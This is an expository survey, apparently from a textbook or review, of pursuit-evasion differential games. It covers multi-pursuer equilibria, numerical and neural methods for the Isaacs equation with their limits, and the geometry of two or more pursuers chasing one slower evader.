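Suppose a pursuer with speed 2 stands on a straight road, with an evader 10 units away on either side. Both evaders run away at speed 1. Whichever evader the pursuer chases first, it catches that one at time 10 and the other at time 50. If the pursuer wants to finish as early as possible, it does not care about the order, so both orders are equilibria. The order matters to each evader, which survives for 10 units of time in one equilibrium and 50 in the other.

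In *Two Approaches for Solving a Group Pursuit Game*, Pankratova and Tarashnina study a game with one pursuer and any number of evaders that act independently, all with simple motion. They construct a Nash equilibrium for this game. They also prove that when players can form coalitions, the core is never empty, meaning the total payoff can always be divided so that every coalition gets at least as much as it could secure by itself.

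Talebi (2017), in *An All-Against-One Game Approach for the Multi-Player Pursuit-Evasion Problem*, compares three ways for pursuers to behave in a linear-quadratic game. A team minimises a weighted sum of its members' costs. Selfish pursuers play a Nash equilibrium with one another and the evader. Greedy pursuers each solve their own pursuit problem and ignore the other pursuers. In one example, three pursuers start at (4, 0), (0, 3) and (2, 1), the evader starts at (3, 3), and the capture radius is 0.1. The team surrounds the evader and catches it at time 1.67. The selfish pursuers go straight for it and catch it at 1.24, while the greedy ones fail to catch it.

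In this example, the evader knows which kind of pursuers it faces and plays the matching strategy. Talebi then ran 10,000 simulations with random cost weights, in which neither side knew the other's weights or strategy. Four of the evader's six strategies matched teams with different weights, one matched selfish pursuers, and one was aimed only at the closest pursuer. The table shows how the pursuers did against the evader strategies that suited them best and worst, for the closest of three sets of starting positions.

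| Pursuers | Highest capture rate | Lowest capture rate |
|---|---|---|
| Team with equal weights | 36% | 15% |
| Team with 80% of the weight on one pursuer (third pursuer) | 66% | 2% |
| Selfish | 74% | 46% |
| Greedy | 31% | 7% |

In *Cooperative, Non-Cooperative And Greedy Pursuers Strategies In Multi-Player Pursuit-Evasion Games*, Talebi, Simaan and Qu (2017) find that the pursuers' best choice depends on the evader's strategy. If both sides choose the strategy with the best worst case, the pursuers are selfish, the evader runs from the closest one, and the capture rate is 46%. The corresponding rate is 40% when the first pursuer starts farther away and 20% when the first and second both do.

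The simulations show how badly an equilibrium strategy can perform when the opponent plays something else, with the third pursuer's team falling from 66% to 2%. They do not show that teamwork is a disadvantage in general. Talebi's team minimises a mixture of distance and effort, not the time until capture, and it assumes an evader that plays a particular equilibrium. A team that shared all its information and aimed for the highest guaranteed capture rate could copy the selfish strategies, so it would do at least as well.

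Casini and Garulli (2025), in *Switching pursuit strategies for multi-pursuer single-evader games*, start from situations in which two of the pursuers can capture the evader in minimum time by themselves. Naive strategies that generally fail can then succeed if the pursuers switch to a suitable two-pursuer game during the chase.

### Pursuers that see only part of the state

A player can sometimes guarantee a result even with incomplete information. Suppose a pursuer with speed 2 starts 10 units from an evader with speed 1 and has a capture radius of 0.1. The pursuer looks once, runs to the spot where it saw the evader, and looks again. The evader moves at half the pursuer's speed, so the distance between them at least halves with each run. Seven looks are enough to guarantee capture within 10 units of time, while after six the evader may still be 0.16 away. A pursuer that sees the evader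 constantly can guarantee capture within 9.9 units of time, which is barely sooner. *Optimal Intermittent Sensing for Pursuit-Evasion Games* (2023) examines a pursuer that can sense only intermittently against an evader that always sees it, and quantifies how much this limit hurts the pursuer's performance.

When several pursuers may each see something different, the team can no longer choose its controls as one player would. Lin, Qu and Simaan (2013), in *Multi-Pursuer Single-Evader Differential Games With Limited Observations*, consider pursuers that see only the agents within their sensing range. They change the pursuers' cost functions just enough that rules based on what each pursuer can see form a Nash equilibrium. These rules do not depend on where the chase starts, but the equilibrium belongs to a slightly different game from the original. *Nash Strategies For Pursuit-Evasion Differential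 Games Involving Limited Observations* (2015) applies the same idea to a well-equipped unmanned vehicle that can see all of its poorly equipped pursuers.

Other researchers prove guarantees for the pursuers without finding an equilibrium. In *Cooperative pursuit with sensing limitations*, Bopardikar, Bullo and Hespanha (2007) study a discrete-time game in which at least three pursuers sweep an area for an evader that moves only when a pursuer senses it. They derive a lower bound on the probability of capture that depends on the pursuers' formation but not on where the evader starts or how it moves. Patra, Surve and colleagues (2026) give strategies for pursuers that do not know which way the evader is heading. These strategies keep the evader surrounded and capture it in finite time whatever it does, with an upper bound on the capture time. Such a bound holds against any evader strategy,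 as a saddle-point guarantee would, but it does not show that the pursuers could not do better with another strategy.

### Who is chasing whom?

A pursuit game normally fixes the roles before the chase begins. In a dogfight, each aircraft can shoot, so each may be the pursuer or the evader. In 1974, Geert Jan Olsder and John Breakwell studied how the roles are determined, and Merz returned to the question in 1985. Weintraub and colleagues describe Merz's version as one in which both agents have capture sets and neither has an assigned role at the start. They also list versions of the game of two cars in which each vehicle can hit targets within a sector around it, as a fighter can.

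When both aircraft are armed, solving the chase once with each as pursuer does not predict the outcome. Suppose aircraft A has speed 2 and a weapon range of 1, while aircraft B has speed 1 and a range of 1.5, and both have simple motion. If only A is armed, it catches B from any starting point. If only B is armed, A can always escape. When both are armed and start more than 1.5 apart, neither can force a win, because A cannot get close enough to fire without first entering B's range, and B cannot catch A.

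A dogfight can end in four ways. Either aircraft may win, both may survive, or both may be destroyed. If one pilot ranks these outcomes in the reverse order of the other, their aims are still opposed. But if both pilots regard mutual destruction as the worst outcome, they share an interest in avoiding it, and the game is no longer zero-sum. Assuming fixed roles removes both this complication and the question of who should attack.

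### A guarantee or a description?

One reply to these objections is that a worst-case model does not have to describe the opponent's motives. Weintraub and colleagues describe the central problem as finding strategies with guaranteed performance "regardless of the actual strategies implemented by the adversary". For example, a ship's captain can use a barrier to prevent collisions without believing that the other captain wants to collide.

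This reply is convincing for many chases because physical limits bound the worst case. An evader with speed 1 cannot outrun a pursuer with speed 2, whatever its aim. In the fuel game, where only the penalty on fuel use limits the speeds, planning for the worst case leaves the evader standing still and gives the pursuer no guarantee. It also fails a pursuer that wants to make the capture itself, because that pursuer would have to plan as if its rivals were helping the evader, and a nearer rival could then always get there first. A worst-case guarantee also depends on the model. The faster aircraft is no longer guaranteed to win once the model allows its target to shoot back.

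Military interests are another possible reason for the emphasis on two opposed sides. Isaacs worked on missiles at RAND, and Weintraub, Pachter and Garcia all worked for US Air Force institutions when they wrote their survey. This helps to explain why researchers chose chases between enemies as their standard examples, but it explains less well why they obtained so few exact results for other games. The US military also supported Starr and Ho's work, through the Joint Services Electronics programme, and Starr and Ho suggested economic uses for it, such as competing firms' dividend policies. Bressan writes that the founding book on game theory, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, already concentrated on two-player zero-sum games. It appeared before Isaacs joined RAND.

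Military planners also have good reasons to care about dogfights and about groups of vehicles that cannot share everything they see, but these problems are less well understood than the two-sided chase. This suggests that military demand is not the main reason most results concern two opposed sides, and that although the field's origin influenced which problems people posed, the mathematics determined which of them they could solve.

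## How far can computation go as players are added?

Each new player adds coordinates to the state, and the computation needed to solve the Isaacs equation grows much faster than the number of coordinates.

### Counting coordinates

With N pursuers and one evader in simple motion on an open plane, describing the positions takes 2(N + 1) numbers. Shifting or rotating the whole scene doesn't change the game, which removes three of them and leaves 2N − 1. For one pursuer, the only number left is the distance r from the straight chase. If every player is a car, each also has a heading, and the total is 3(N + 1) − 3 = 3N.

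The most direct way to solve the equation numerically is to store the value at grid points. The table is based on 100 points along each axis.

| Pursuers | Coordinates, simple motion | Grid points | Coordinates, cars | Grid points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 3 | 10⁶ |
| 2 | 3 | 10⁶ | 6 | 10¹² |
| 3 | 5 | 10¹⁰ | 9 | 10¹⁸ |
| 4 | 7 | 10¹⁴ | 12 | 10²⁴ |

At eight bytes per point, a grid for four pursuers in simple motion needs 800 terabytes, and halving the grid spacing multiplies that by 128. Bellman called this growth the **curse of dimensionality**. These figures assume an empty plane, which allows three coordinates to be dropped. A wall, an obstacle or a target to defend restores them and raises the memory needed.

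Bernhard judged in 2015 that no practical solution method exists beyond three or four state dimensions, counting time as a dimension if the game changes with it. He traced the limit to the lack of a two-sided maximum principle, which forces the analyst to solve the game for all states at once. By this measure, a game in simple motion can be solved in practice with two pursuers but not with three. For some larger games, geometry gives the value directly, without computation over a grid of states.

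### How a grid method works

The capture time is awkward to store, because it can be infinite and can jump at a barrier. Many programs therefore compute a different quantity. Let ℓ(x) be the distance between the bodies minus the capture radius, and let W(x, τ) be the smallest ℓ that the pursuer can force at some moment within time τ. The pursuer can force capture within τ wherever W ≤ 0. This W changes continuously with the state, even across a barrier, and satisfies

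∂W/∂τ = min{0, min_u max_v ∇W·f}, with W(x, 0) = ℓ(x).

Because of the outer minimum, a capture still counts if the bodies later separate. In the straight chase with capture radius l, the equation gives W = r − l − (k − 1)τ until the bodies meet. W reaches zero at r = l + (k − 1)τ, which matches the value found earlier.

A **level-set method** stores W at every grid point. At each time step it estimates ∇W from neighbouring points, works out both sides' best controls, and updates W. The step must be short enough that the state moves less than about one cell.

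A **semi-Lagrangian scheme** applies the tenet of transition directly, usually to the capture time. For each grid point and each available pair of controls, it finds the state after a time h and interpolates the stored value there. It then takes the minimum over u and the maximum over v, adds h, and repeats until the values stop changing. In seven dimensions, ordinary interpolation uses the values at all 128 corners of a grid cell for every pair of controls.

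The third approach answers only the game of kind. Pierre Cardaliaguet, Marc Quincampoix and Patrick Saint-Pierre developed it from viability theory, the study of which states allow a system to stay within given limits. The program starts with every state outside the capture set and repeatedly deletes those from which the pursuer can force the next state out of the remaining set, whatever the evader does. When no more states can be deleted, those that remain form the evader's safe set, called a **viability kernel** (or, with an opponent, a discriminating kernel). Bernhard notes that this approach needs less regularity in the data than others. However, the program still has to visit the grid points.

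In a typical run reported in *DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020), a standard level-set program computed the starting states from which one car can force a collision with another within one second. Both cars drive at 0.75 m/s with a turning radius of 0.25 m, and a collision means coming within 0.25 m of each other. The program used a grid of 101 × 101 × 101, about a million points. Without the reduction to three coordinates, the same game has six, which Bansal and Tomlin consider intractable for such a program. They put the practical limit for grids at about five dimensions. Others have tried seven with very coarse grids, but the errors accumulated quickly.

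### The linear-quadratic exception

Bernhard names one exception to his limit, the linear-quadratic game. Ho, Bryson and Baron published the classic pursuit version in 1965.

Consider an interceptor and a target that close on each other at a constant speed and will pass at a fixed time. Only the sideways separation y matters, and the two sides control it through their sideways accelerations: ÿ = v − u. The pursuer minimises, and the evader maximises,

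½ b y(T)² + ½ ∫ (u²/p − v²/e) dt,

where b is the weight on the final miss, and a larger p or e means cheaper manoeuvring for that side. With τ the time left, let z = y + ẏτ. This is the miss that would result if neither side accelerated again, and it changes at the rate τ(v − u), so z and τ are all the state the game needs.

Trying a value of the form ½Sz² in the Isaacs equation gives u = pτSz for the pursuer, v = eτSz for the evader, and

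dS/dτ = −(p − e)τ²S², with S = b at τ = 0.

The solution is 1/S = 1/b + (p − e)τ³/3. If the weight on the miss grows without limit, the pursuer's rule becomes

u = 3/(1 − e/p) · z/τ².

For small angles, z/τ² is the closing speed times the rate at which the line of sight to the target rotates. The rule is therefore **proportional navigation**, a standard guidance law in which a missile accelerates sideways in proportion to that rotation rate. The constant in front is 3 against a target that cannot manoeuvre and 4 if e is a quarter of p. If e exceeds p and b is finite, S becomes infinite at a finite τ, and in longer games the evader can make the payoff as large as it likes.

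With n coordinates, S becomes a symmetric matrix that obeys a similar equation, called a Riccati equation, which one backward integration solves. For four pursuers in the plane, with positions and velocities relative to the evader, n is 16 and S has 136 distinct entries. The grid in the table needed 10¹⁴ numbers for four pursuers, even without velocities.

The linear-quadratic game takes less computation because it penalises effort instead of bounding it. With two seconds left and a predicted miss of 500 m, the rule with constant 3 gives an acceleration of 375 m/s², or about 38 times gravity. If the missile cannot turn that hard, the guarantee no longer applies. With many pursuers, capture by any one of them depends on the smallest of several distances. A minimum is not a quadratic function, so a linear-quadratic team has to minimise something else, such as a weighted sum of squared distances.

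### Training a network on the Isaacs equation

A neural network can represent a function of many variables without a grid. Bansal and Tomlin train one to output W for any state and time. They draw random states and times, compute the network's derivatives exactly by automatic differentiation, and adjust its weights to reduce two errors. The first is the difference between the network's output and ℓ at the end of the game, and the second is the **residual**, the amount by which the network fails to satisfy the equation. Training needs no solved examples. It starts at the final time, where the answer is known, and gradually extends backward. The network uses sine functions as its nonlinear units because the more common piecewise-linear units represent gradients poorly. With other units, the error was at least ten times larger.

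For the two cars, training took about 16 hours on one graphics processor, and the computed capture set differed from the grid's by 0.43% of volume. The six-coordinate version took 17 hours and was about as accurate. Bansal and Tomlin then added a second evader, for a total of nine coordinates. From some positions, the pursuer can force the two evaders to collide with each other, and analyzing each pair separately does not reveal this. Bansal and Tomlin do not expect the method to overcome the curse of dimensionality in general, but suggest that the values of common robotic systems have a simpler hidden structure.

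Later work reaches far higher dimensions, but the number of coordinates is a poor measure of how hard a game is. Li, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation*, begin with a chase whose state is the distance and the evader's energy advantage, and compute the capture set to within 0.11% of volume. They reach 50 dimensions by combining independent pairs. Since no pair affects another, the exact value is the smallest of the separate two-coordinate values, which could be computed on a grid. Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, report benchmarks with up to 80 dimensions, but the 80-dimensional benchmark has only one player and also splits into separate parts.

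*HJ-Gauss* (Molu, Renganathan and Cho, 2026) uses neither a grid nor a neural network. It estimates the value at a chosen state by averaging over random points around it, so memory grows in proportion to the number of coordinates. On two-player chases, its relative errors against grid solutions were between 3% and 20%. The paper also runs a 45-dimensional game, for which a grid with 100 points per axis would need 10⁹⁰ cells. The iteration converges almost perfectly there, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because for most games it converges to the solution of an approximating equation.

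### From a small residual to a certificate

A network can have a low training error and still get the value wrong. The zigzag function for the swimmer in a channel satisfied its equation everywhere except at the kinks, and random samples almost never land on a kink. A network can therefore learn a rounded-off version of the zigzag and still have a tiny average residual.

*Physics-Informed Learning for Multiplayer Differential Games* (Adams, Cullen and Alpcan, 2026) adds an artificial viscosity term, −νΔV, and shrinks ν during training. ΔV measures the curvature of V, and the term penalizes sharp valleys but allows sharp peaks, consistent with the definition of a viscosity solution.

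Accuracy also depends on where the training samples are placed. In *Certified Approximation of Probabilistic Reachable Sets via Parabolic Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs Equations*, Gim, Yang and Kim (2026) trained the same network twice, with the same nominal budget, on a ten-dimensional quadrotor game with random noise. The error on the slices they checked was 1.15% when they concentrated samples where the probability of reaching the target changes, and 99.6% when they sampled uniformly, which is about the error of a network that outputs zero everywhere. Their reference solution is a product of smaller games, which may differ from the value of the full game.

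Certification requires a bound on the residual at every state. Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, use a solver that either finds a state where the residual is too large or proves that none exists. They retrain the network near any such state and run the solver again. If the final error is at most ε₁ and the residual at most ε₂, the learned value lies within ε₁ + ε₂τ of the true one. The case study has two coordinates and one player.

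Gim and colleagues complete a certificate for a game on a line. One side pushes a point towards the interval from −0.5 to 0.5 at speeds up to 1, the other resists at speeds up to 0.5, and noise disturbs the motion. The certificate proves that the first side can guarantee at least an even chance of having the point in the interval at time 1 if the point starts within 0.546 of the centre, and that it cannot if the point starts between 1.332 and 2.258 from the centre. It does not settle the starting distances between 0.546 and 1.332. The proof checks about 441,000 small cells of time and position, at least about 200,000 for each of two bounding functions. At the same fineness, a game with three coordinates would need around 4 × 10¹⁰ cells per function, so the checking stage is subject to the curse of dimensionality.

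Adams and colleagues extend the idea to several players with separate costs. They bound how much any one player could gain by deviating, using the worst residual, the worst error at the final time and the size of the viscosity term. Their larger example has three pursuers and one evader in 25 dimensions. The bounds can stay large when the solution has a kink. A smooth network has to round off the swimmer's peak, so its slope passes through zero, and there the equation is off by 1 however closely the network fits. Artificial viscosity can cancel that error, but then the viscosity term in the bound stays large.

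*ConDR* (2026) has a more modest aim. Its training biases the learned capture set towards being too large, so a state labelled safe is more likely to be safe.

### Learning by self-play

Reinforcement learning can train the steering rules directly, without computing the value function. In **self-play**, one network steers the pursuer and another the evader, and each improves by trial and error against the other. The method needs only a simulator, and it can handle drones that see only part of the scene.

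In *AgilePE* (2026), each drone learns from 131,072 simulated time steps per update, collected from 2,048 arenas running in parallel. In two runs of plain self-play, the rate at which the pursuer kept the evader in its field of view rose from 0.16 to 0.91 and 0.79. All saddle points of a zero-sum game have the same payoff, so if this rate were the payoff, two runs that had both reached a saddle point would have the same rate.

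Against the evader saved after 10,000 updates, the pursuer from the same stage did best, and later pursuers did worse. The pursuer may have been adapting to its current opponent and forgetting earlier ones. Fictitious self-play, which the experiments also include, counters such forgetting by training against a population of past opponents.

Feng and colleagues pit learned strategies against those of a planner that simulates many random courses and steers towards the better ones. Two cars chase a third, which can briefly go twice as fast, in a walled field with an obstacle in the middle. The state has ten coordinates instead of seven because of the walls and obstacle. Each entry shows how often the pursuers caught the third car.

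| | Planner evader | Learned evader |
|---|---|---|
| Planner pursuers | 36% | 0% |
| Learned pursuers | 88% | 42% |

If the learned pair were a saddle point, the learned pursuers would catch every other evader at least 42% of the time, and no other pursuers would catch the learned evader more often than that. The results in the table meet both conditions, but they cover only one alternative on each side, and the planner pursuers do not cooperate. With 50 trials per pairing, the 42% is also uncertain by about seven percentage points either way.

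### How a good value can give a bad strategy

Each side reads its steering from the gradient of the value. Bernhard therefore warns that a numerical method must get the gradient right as well as the value. Take the straight chase with k = 2 and point capture, where V = r, and suppose a computer returns

V̂ = r + 0.01 sin(2πr/0.05).

At a distance of 10, this is wrong by at most 0.1%. But its slope varies between −0.26 and 2.26, and it is negative over about a fifth of each ripple, where the pursuer turns around and runs away from the evader. If the evader flees from a starting distance of 10, the pursuer should catch it at time 10. Instead, the pursuer closes the distance to about 9.98 and never gets closer, because any further advance makes it retreat.

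Training on the Isaacs equation discourages such ripples, because the equation contains the gradient and the residual of the rippled V̂ exceeds 1 in places. A bound on the residual preserves a weaker form of the saddle-point guarantee. Suppose V̂ is smooth, zero at capture and positive elsewhere, and satisfies the equation to within ε < 1 at every state. A pursuer that steers by V̂ then reduces V̂ at a rate of at least 1 − ε, whatever the evader does, so capture comes by time V̂/(1 − ε). An evader that steers by V̂ lasts at least V̂/(1 + ε). With V̂ = 10 at the start and ε = 0.1, these times are 11.1 and 9.1. The proof is that of the verification theorem with an error term, and it fails if ε is only an average over sampled states.

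Feng and colleagues avoid using the gradient. In their games the best control usually lies at an extreme, such as a full left or full right turn, so they compare the learned values one time step ahead under each extreme. In the rippled example, such a comparison picks the right option whenever the true values differ by more than 0.02. However, the method misses the exact optimum in games where the best control lies between the extremes.

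Simulated play can expose the problem. For a noisy version of the two-car game, Gim and colleagues trained a network whose values on one slice were within about 3% of a grid solution. They then took 1,000 starts where the network estimated the pursuer's chance of success at between 0.4 and 0.5, and simulated 1,000 chases from each, with both sides steering by the network. The pursuer succeeded 30% of the time on average. It succeeded 15% of the time with half the noise and 41% of the time with five times the noise, which smooths the value. Gim and colleagues do not separate the effect of poor steering from the effects of the smoothed target and the time steps.

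Grid solutions also make errors. In a four-dimensional collision game where one vehicle turns faster and the other can change speed, Feng and colleagues ran 20,000 simulations with strategies from a grid solution. In 1,569 of them, the vehicles collided after starting from a state that the solution had marked as safe. Their network made 206 such errors.

The effect of an error depends on where it occurs. *From open-loop representations to closed-loop feedback implementations in differential games* uses neural networks to learn the feedback rules from solved paths. In its results for the prying-pedestrian game, updating the steering less often than the opponent is a disadvantage near the dispersal surface but makes almost no difference near the universal surface.

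The strictest test of a learned strategy is to fix it and compute the opponent's best reply, which is a one-sided control problem. This problem has as many coordinates as the game, so for large teams the reply usually has to come from another trained network. If that network wins, the strategy has a weakness, but a loss doesn't rule one out because a better opponent might still win.

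## How do two pursuers cut the time needed to catch a slower evader?

In the game of two cutters and a fugitive ship, two fast boats chase a slower ship on the open sea. All three have simple motion, and the chase ends when either cutter reaches the ship's position. The cutters form one side, and the payoff is the capture time. According to Pachter, Von Moll and colleagues (2019), in *Two-on-One Pursuit*, the mathematician Hugo Steinhaus posed the game in 1925. Isaacs solved it in his book but gave no proof.

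Either cutter could catch the ship alone, so the problem is to find how much time the second one saves. Weintraub and colleagues point out that the time saved matters when the ship is running for a safe haven. Pachter and his co-authors are motivated by missile defense, where defenders usually fire two missiles at an incoming threat. If each hits with probability 0.8, independently of the other, at least one hits with probability 0.96. Guiding the two missiles as a team could improve on that.

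### The Apollonius circle

Under simple motion the optimal paths are straight, so the analysis starts with the points that two bodies can reach at the same moment. Let the evader have speed 1 and the pursuer speed k > 1. Put the evader at the origin and the pursuer at (−r, 0). They reach a point (x, y) together if its distance from the pursuer is k times its distance from the evader:

(x + r)² + y² = k²(x² + y²).

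This equation describes the **Apollonius circle**. Its centre lies r/(k² − 1) beyond the evader, on the line from the pursuer through the evader, and its radius is kr/(k² − 1). The evader can run straight to any point inside the circle before the pursuer, so the inside is the evader's dominance region. The point of the circle farthest from the evader is r/(k − 1) away, and the straight chase ends there.

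Weintraub and colleagues give the same offset and radius, but their coordinates for the centre use the radius instead of the offset. That misprint would make the circle pass through the evader.

If the evader runs straight at an angle δ from "directly away", it meets the circle after a time

T(δ) = r (cos δ + √(cos² δ + k² − 1)) / (k² − 1).

This is the soonest the pursuer can catch the evader on that course. For r = 10, k = 2 and a right angle, the time is 5.77, the same as in the chase where the pursuer knew the evader's course in advance.

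According to *One Apollonius Circle is Enough for Many Pursuit-Evasion Games* (2021), the Apollonius circle is the exact boundary of the dominance region only under simple motion, in an open plane and with point capture. With a positive capture radius, the boundary is instead an egg-shaped curve called a Cartesian oval.

### When both pursuers matter

Against two pursuers, the evader is safe only inside both circles. If it runs straight, the pursuers can catch it where its path leaves this overlap, so its best straight course is toward the point of the overlap farthest from its current position. That point is either a corner, where the two circles cross, or the point on one circle farthest from that circle's pursuer.

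To find out whether both pursuers matter, suppose the evader runs directly away from pursuer P₁, which would catch it after time r₁/(k₁ − 1). If P₂ cannot intercept it sooner on that course, P₂ is irrelevant and the game is a straight chase by P₁. Swapping the pursuers tests whether P₁ is irrelevant. If neither pursuer is irrelevant, both catch the evader at the same moment, at the crossing point farther from it. The possible states therefore fall into three regions: capture by P₁ alone, capture by P₂ alone and simultaneous capture.

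For pursuers of equal speed the test is very simple. Place them at (0, a) and (0, −a), and the evader at (x, y). An evader that runs directly away from the northern pursuer would be at height (ky − a)/(k − 1) when that pursuer caught it. The southern pursuer can get there sooner if this height is negative, that is, if y < a/k. By symmetry, both pursuers take part when

|y| ≤ a/k.

The region of simultaneous capture is therefore a strip around the perpendicular bisector of the line between the pursuers. The strip covers every value of x, so both pursuers capture an evader inside the strip at the same time, even if the evader starts far from the line between them.

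Inside the strip the aim point is (X, 0), with

X = [k²x ± √(k²x² + (k² − 1)(a² − k²y²))] / (k² − 1),

where the sign is that of x. The capture time is √(X² + a²)/k. Pachter and his co-authors derive this formula with the pursuers' speed set to 1. During the chase all three bodies run straight to the aim point, and the triangle they form shrinks without changing shape. A player that recalculates the aim point along the way therefore gets the same answer.

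Suppose the pursuers start at (0, 3) and (0, −3) with speed k = 2, and the evader starts at the origin with speed 1. Either pursuer alone would need 3 units of time to catch the evader. The pursuers' Apollonius circles have radius 2 and centres at (0, −1) and (0, 1), and the circles cross at (√3, 0) and (−√3, 0). The evader runs to either point, and both pursuers arrive with it at time √3, about 1.73. If both pursuers used pure pursuit, the evader could run along the x-axis and avoid capture for 2 units of time.

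If the evader starts at (0, −6) instead, the southern pursuer is still 3 units away and catches it at (0, −9) at time 3. By then the northern pursuer has only reached (0, −3), so it does not help. The northern pursuer's circle has radius 6 and surrounds the southern pursuer's circle.

Pachter and colleagues show that sometimes only one pursuer matters even when the two circles cross. If the evader is at (4, −2), the circles cross at (7.52, 0), about 4.05 from the evader. The evader lasts longer by running directly away from the southern pursuer, which catches it at (8, −1) at time 4.12. The northern pursuer could reach that point only at time 4.47.

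The second pursuer helps most when the evader is midway between the two pursuers. Together they then need time a/√(k² − 1) to catch it, whereas one alone needs a/(k − 1). In the table, each pursuer starts 3 units from the evader.

| Speed ratio k | One pursuer | Two pursuers | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 30 | 6.55 | 78% |
| 1.25 | 12 | 4.00 | 67% |
| 1.5 | 6 | 2.68 | 55% |
| 2 | 3 | 1.73 | 42% |
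| 3 | 1.5 | 1.06 | 29% |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 18% |

No other position gives a larger proportional saving. If the nearer pursuer is at distance r, the evader can always last at least r/√(k² − 1) by running at right angles to the line from that pursuer, toward the side away from the other one. The savings are largest when the pursuers are only slightly faster than the evader, because a lone pursuer then needs a long time to close the gap from behind.

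### Proving that the pursuers can guarantee this time

If the evader runs straight to the aim point, neither pursuer can catch it before it arrives, so it lasts at least as long as the formula predicts. Proving this half of the saddle point takes no calculus. The pursuers' half is harder to prove because the evader may turn at any moment. The pursuers steer towards the current aim point, and the proof must show that the predicted time to capture then falls at a rate of at least 1 whatever the evader does.

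Garcia, Fuchs and colleagues (2017), in *A Geometric Approach for the Cooperative Two-Pursuer One-Evader Differential Game*, verified Isaacs' solution, and Weintraub and colleagues later gave a fuller proof. Where one pursuer is irrelevant, the value is r/(k − 1) and the check is the same as for the straight chase. For simultaneous capture, let T₁ and T₂ be the times the two pursuers need if the evader holds its course. Weintraub and colleagues write the value as

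V = w₁T₁ + w₂T₂, with w₁ + w₂ = 1.

On the course to the aim point T₁ = T₂, so any weights give the right number. They choose the weights so that a small change in the evader's course leaves the weighted average unchanged. Such weights exist and are positive, because turning slightly lengthens one of the two times and shortens the other. As the positions change, the aim point changes too, but with these weights its effect on V cancels. What remains is

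∇V = w₁∇T₁ + w₂∇T₂.

The same weights make the evader's part of this gradient point along its course to the aim point. Each pursuer's part shows that its best heading is also toward the aim point. When all three head there, T₁ and T₂ both fall by one unit per unit of time, so V does too, and the Isaacs equation holds.

In the example, both weights are ½ when the evader is just to the right of the origin. The evader's motion raises V at a rate of 1/3 and each pursuer's motion lowers it at a rate of 2/3, so V changes at a total rate of −1.

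At the strip's edge, the weight on the pursuer that is irrelevant outside the strip reaches zero. V and its gradient then match those of the straight chase, so the verification theorem applies across the boundary.

### A tie between two aim points

The proof excludes one set of states. If the evader is on the line between the pursuers and both take part in the capture, the two crossing points are equally far away. For an evader at (x, 0) in the example,

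V = (|x| + √(4x² + 27))/3,

which has a kink at x = 0, where its slope jumps from −1/3 to 1/3. The states with such a tie form a dispersal surface, like the dispersal line behind the chauffeur's car.

The value V still passes the viscosity test at the kink. Because the kink is a valley, the test uses smooth functions that touch V from below, whose gradients are mixtures of the gradients on the two sides. In an equal mixture, the evader's part cancels and the Isaacs expression equals 1 − 2/√3, about −0.15. Every other mixture gives a number between that and 0, so the expression is never positive, as the test requires.

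At any point on the surface, each side must choose left or right without knowing the other's choice. If both choose the same direction, the evader stays level with the pursuers and the tie persists, which Isaacs called the perpetual dilemma. If the pursuers go right while the evader goes left, the tie breaks and the pursuers turn round. In the example, pursuers who take 0.1 units of time to notice their mistake catch the evader at about 1.80 instead of 1.73. The extra time shrinks in proportion to the delay.

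An evader could try to exploit the tie by standing still at the origin. The pursuers set off towards the right-hand point, which leaves the evader slightly to the left of the line between them. The left-hand point is now farther from the evader, so the pursuers turn towards that point, pass to the other side of the evader, and turn again. The shorter the time between corrections, the faster their headings switch back and forth, which is called **chattering**.

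This slows the pursuers' approach but does not delay capture beyond the value of the game. Their sideways movements cancel, so each approaches the evader at speed √3 instead of 2 and covers the 3 units in time 3/√3 = √3, which is the value. Running straight at a motionless evader would take only 1.5, but the same pure pursuit lets a moving evader last 2. Von Moll, Pachter and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Policies for a Multiple Pursuer Single Evader Differential Game*, likewise find that the evader gains nothing by standing still in the two-pursuer game.

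### Three or more pursuers

When several faster pursuers chase one evader, its safe region is the overlap of all their Apollonius circles. *Pursuit-evasion of an Evader by Multiple Pursuers* (Von Moll, Casbeer and colleagues, 2018) extends the two-pursuer geometry to any number of pursuers. An encircled evader gains the option of running to a point inside the safe region and waiting there for the pursuers, by switching direction very quickly if it cannot stop.

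For pursuers of equal speed, the aim point is therefore the point in the safe region farthest from its nearest pursuer. The predicted capture time is that distance divided by the pursuers' speed, k. Pachter, Von Moll and colleagues (2020), in *Cooperative Pursuit by Multiple Pursuers of a Single Evader*, compare this to siting a polluting factory as far as possible from the nearest town. With two pursuers, the rule gives Isaacs' solution.

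The evader doesn't have to search the whole region, because only a few kinds of point can be best:

- **One pursuer:** the point of its circle directly opposite it, if that point is in the safe region.
- **Two pursuers:** a corner of the safe region, where their circles cross.
- **Three pursuers:** the centre of the circle through their positions, if it is in the safe region.

Four pursuers can arrive together only if they happen to lie on one circle. Otherwise, at most three take part in the capture, however many join the chase. If the evader starts outside the polygon formed by the pursuers, at most two do. Pachter and his co-authors suggest that the remaining pursuers head straight for the evader to take advantage of any mistake it makes.

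The evader's half of the argument still works, since the evader can last at least the predicted time by running to this point and waiting there. The pursuers' half can fail. Suppose three pursuers stand at the corners of an equilateral triangle with the evader at its centre, k is 1.25, and each pursuer needs one unit of time to reach the centre. If the pursuers knew its path in advance, an evader running straight through a gap between two of them would last only 0.89. Under the rule, the evader therefore stays where it is, and the predicted capture time is 1.

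Von Moll and colleagues simulated an evader that runs for a gap between two of three pursuers while the pursuers keep recalculating their aim point. The evader lasted 1.2 time units. Pachter and his co-authors put the gain from the same manoeuvre at about 12%. At first all three pursuers head for the centre of their triangle, but at time 0.2 the corner in front of the evader becomes an equally good aim point. When the two pursuers beside the gap turn towards the corner, they approach it at full speed but approach the centre at only two thirds of full speed, because they no longer head straight for it. The centre then becomes the better aim point again, so they turn back, and their headings chatter, switching repeatedly between the two points.

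In the two-pursuer tie, each wrong turn did no harm in the end, but here the losses add up, and smaller time steps barely reduce them. Committing to one point does not help either. If the two pursuers commit to the corner, the evader can turn back to the centre and last longer than 1. If they commit to the centre, the evader can run away from them. This problem does not arise in this chase if k is at least 2, because the two aim points then never tie.

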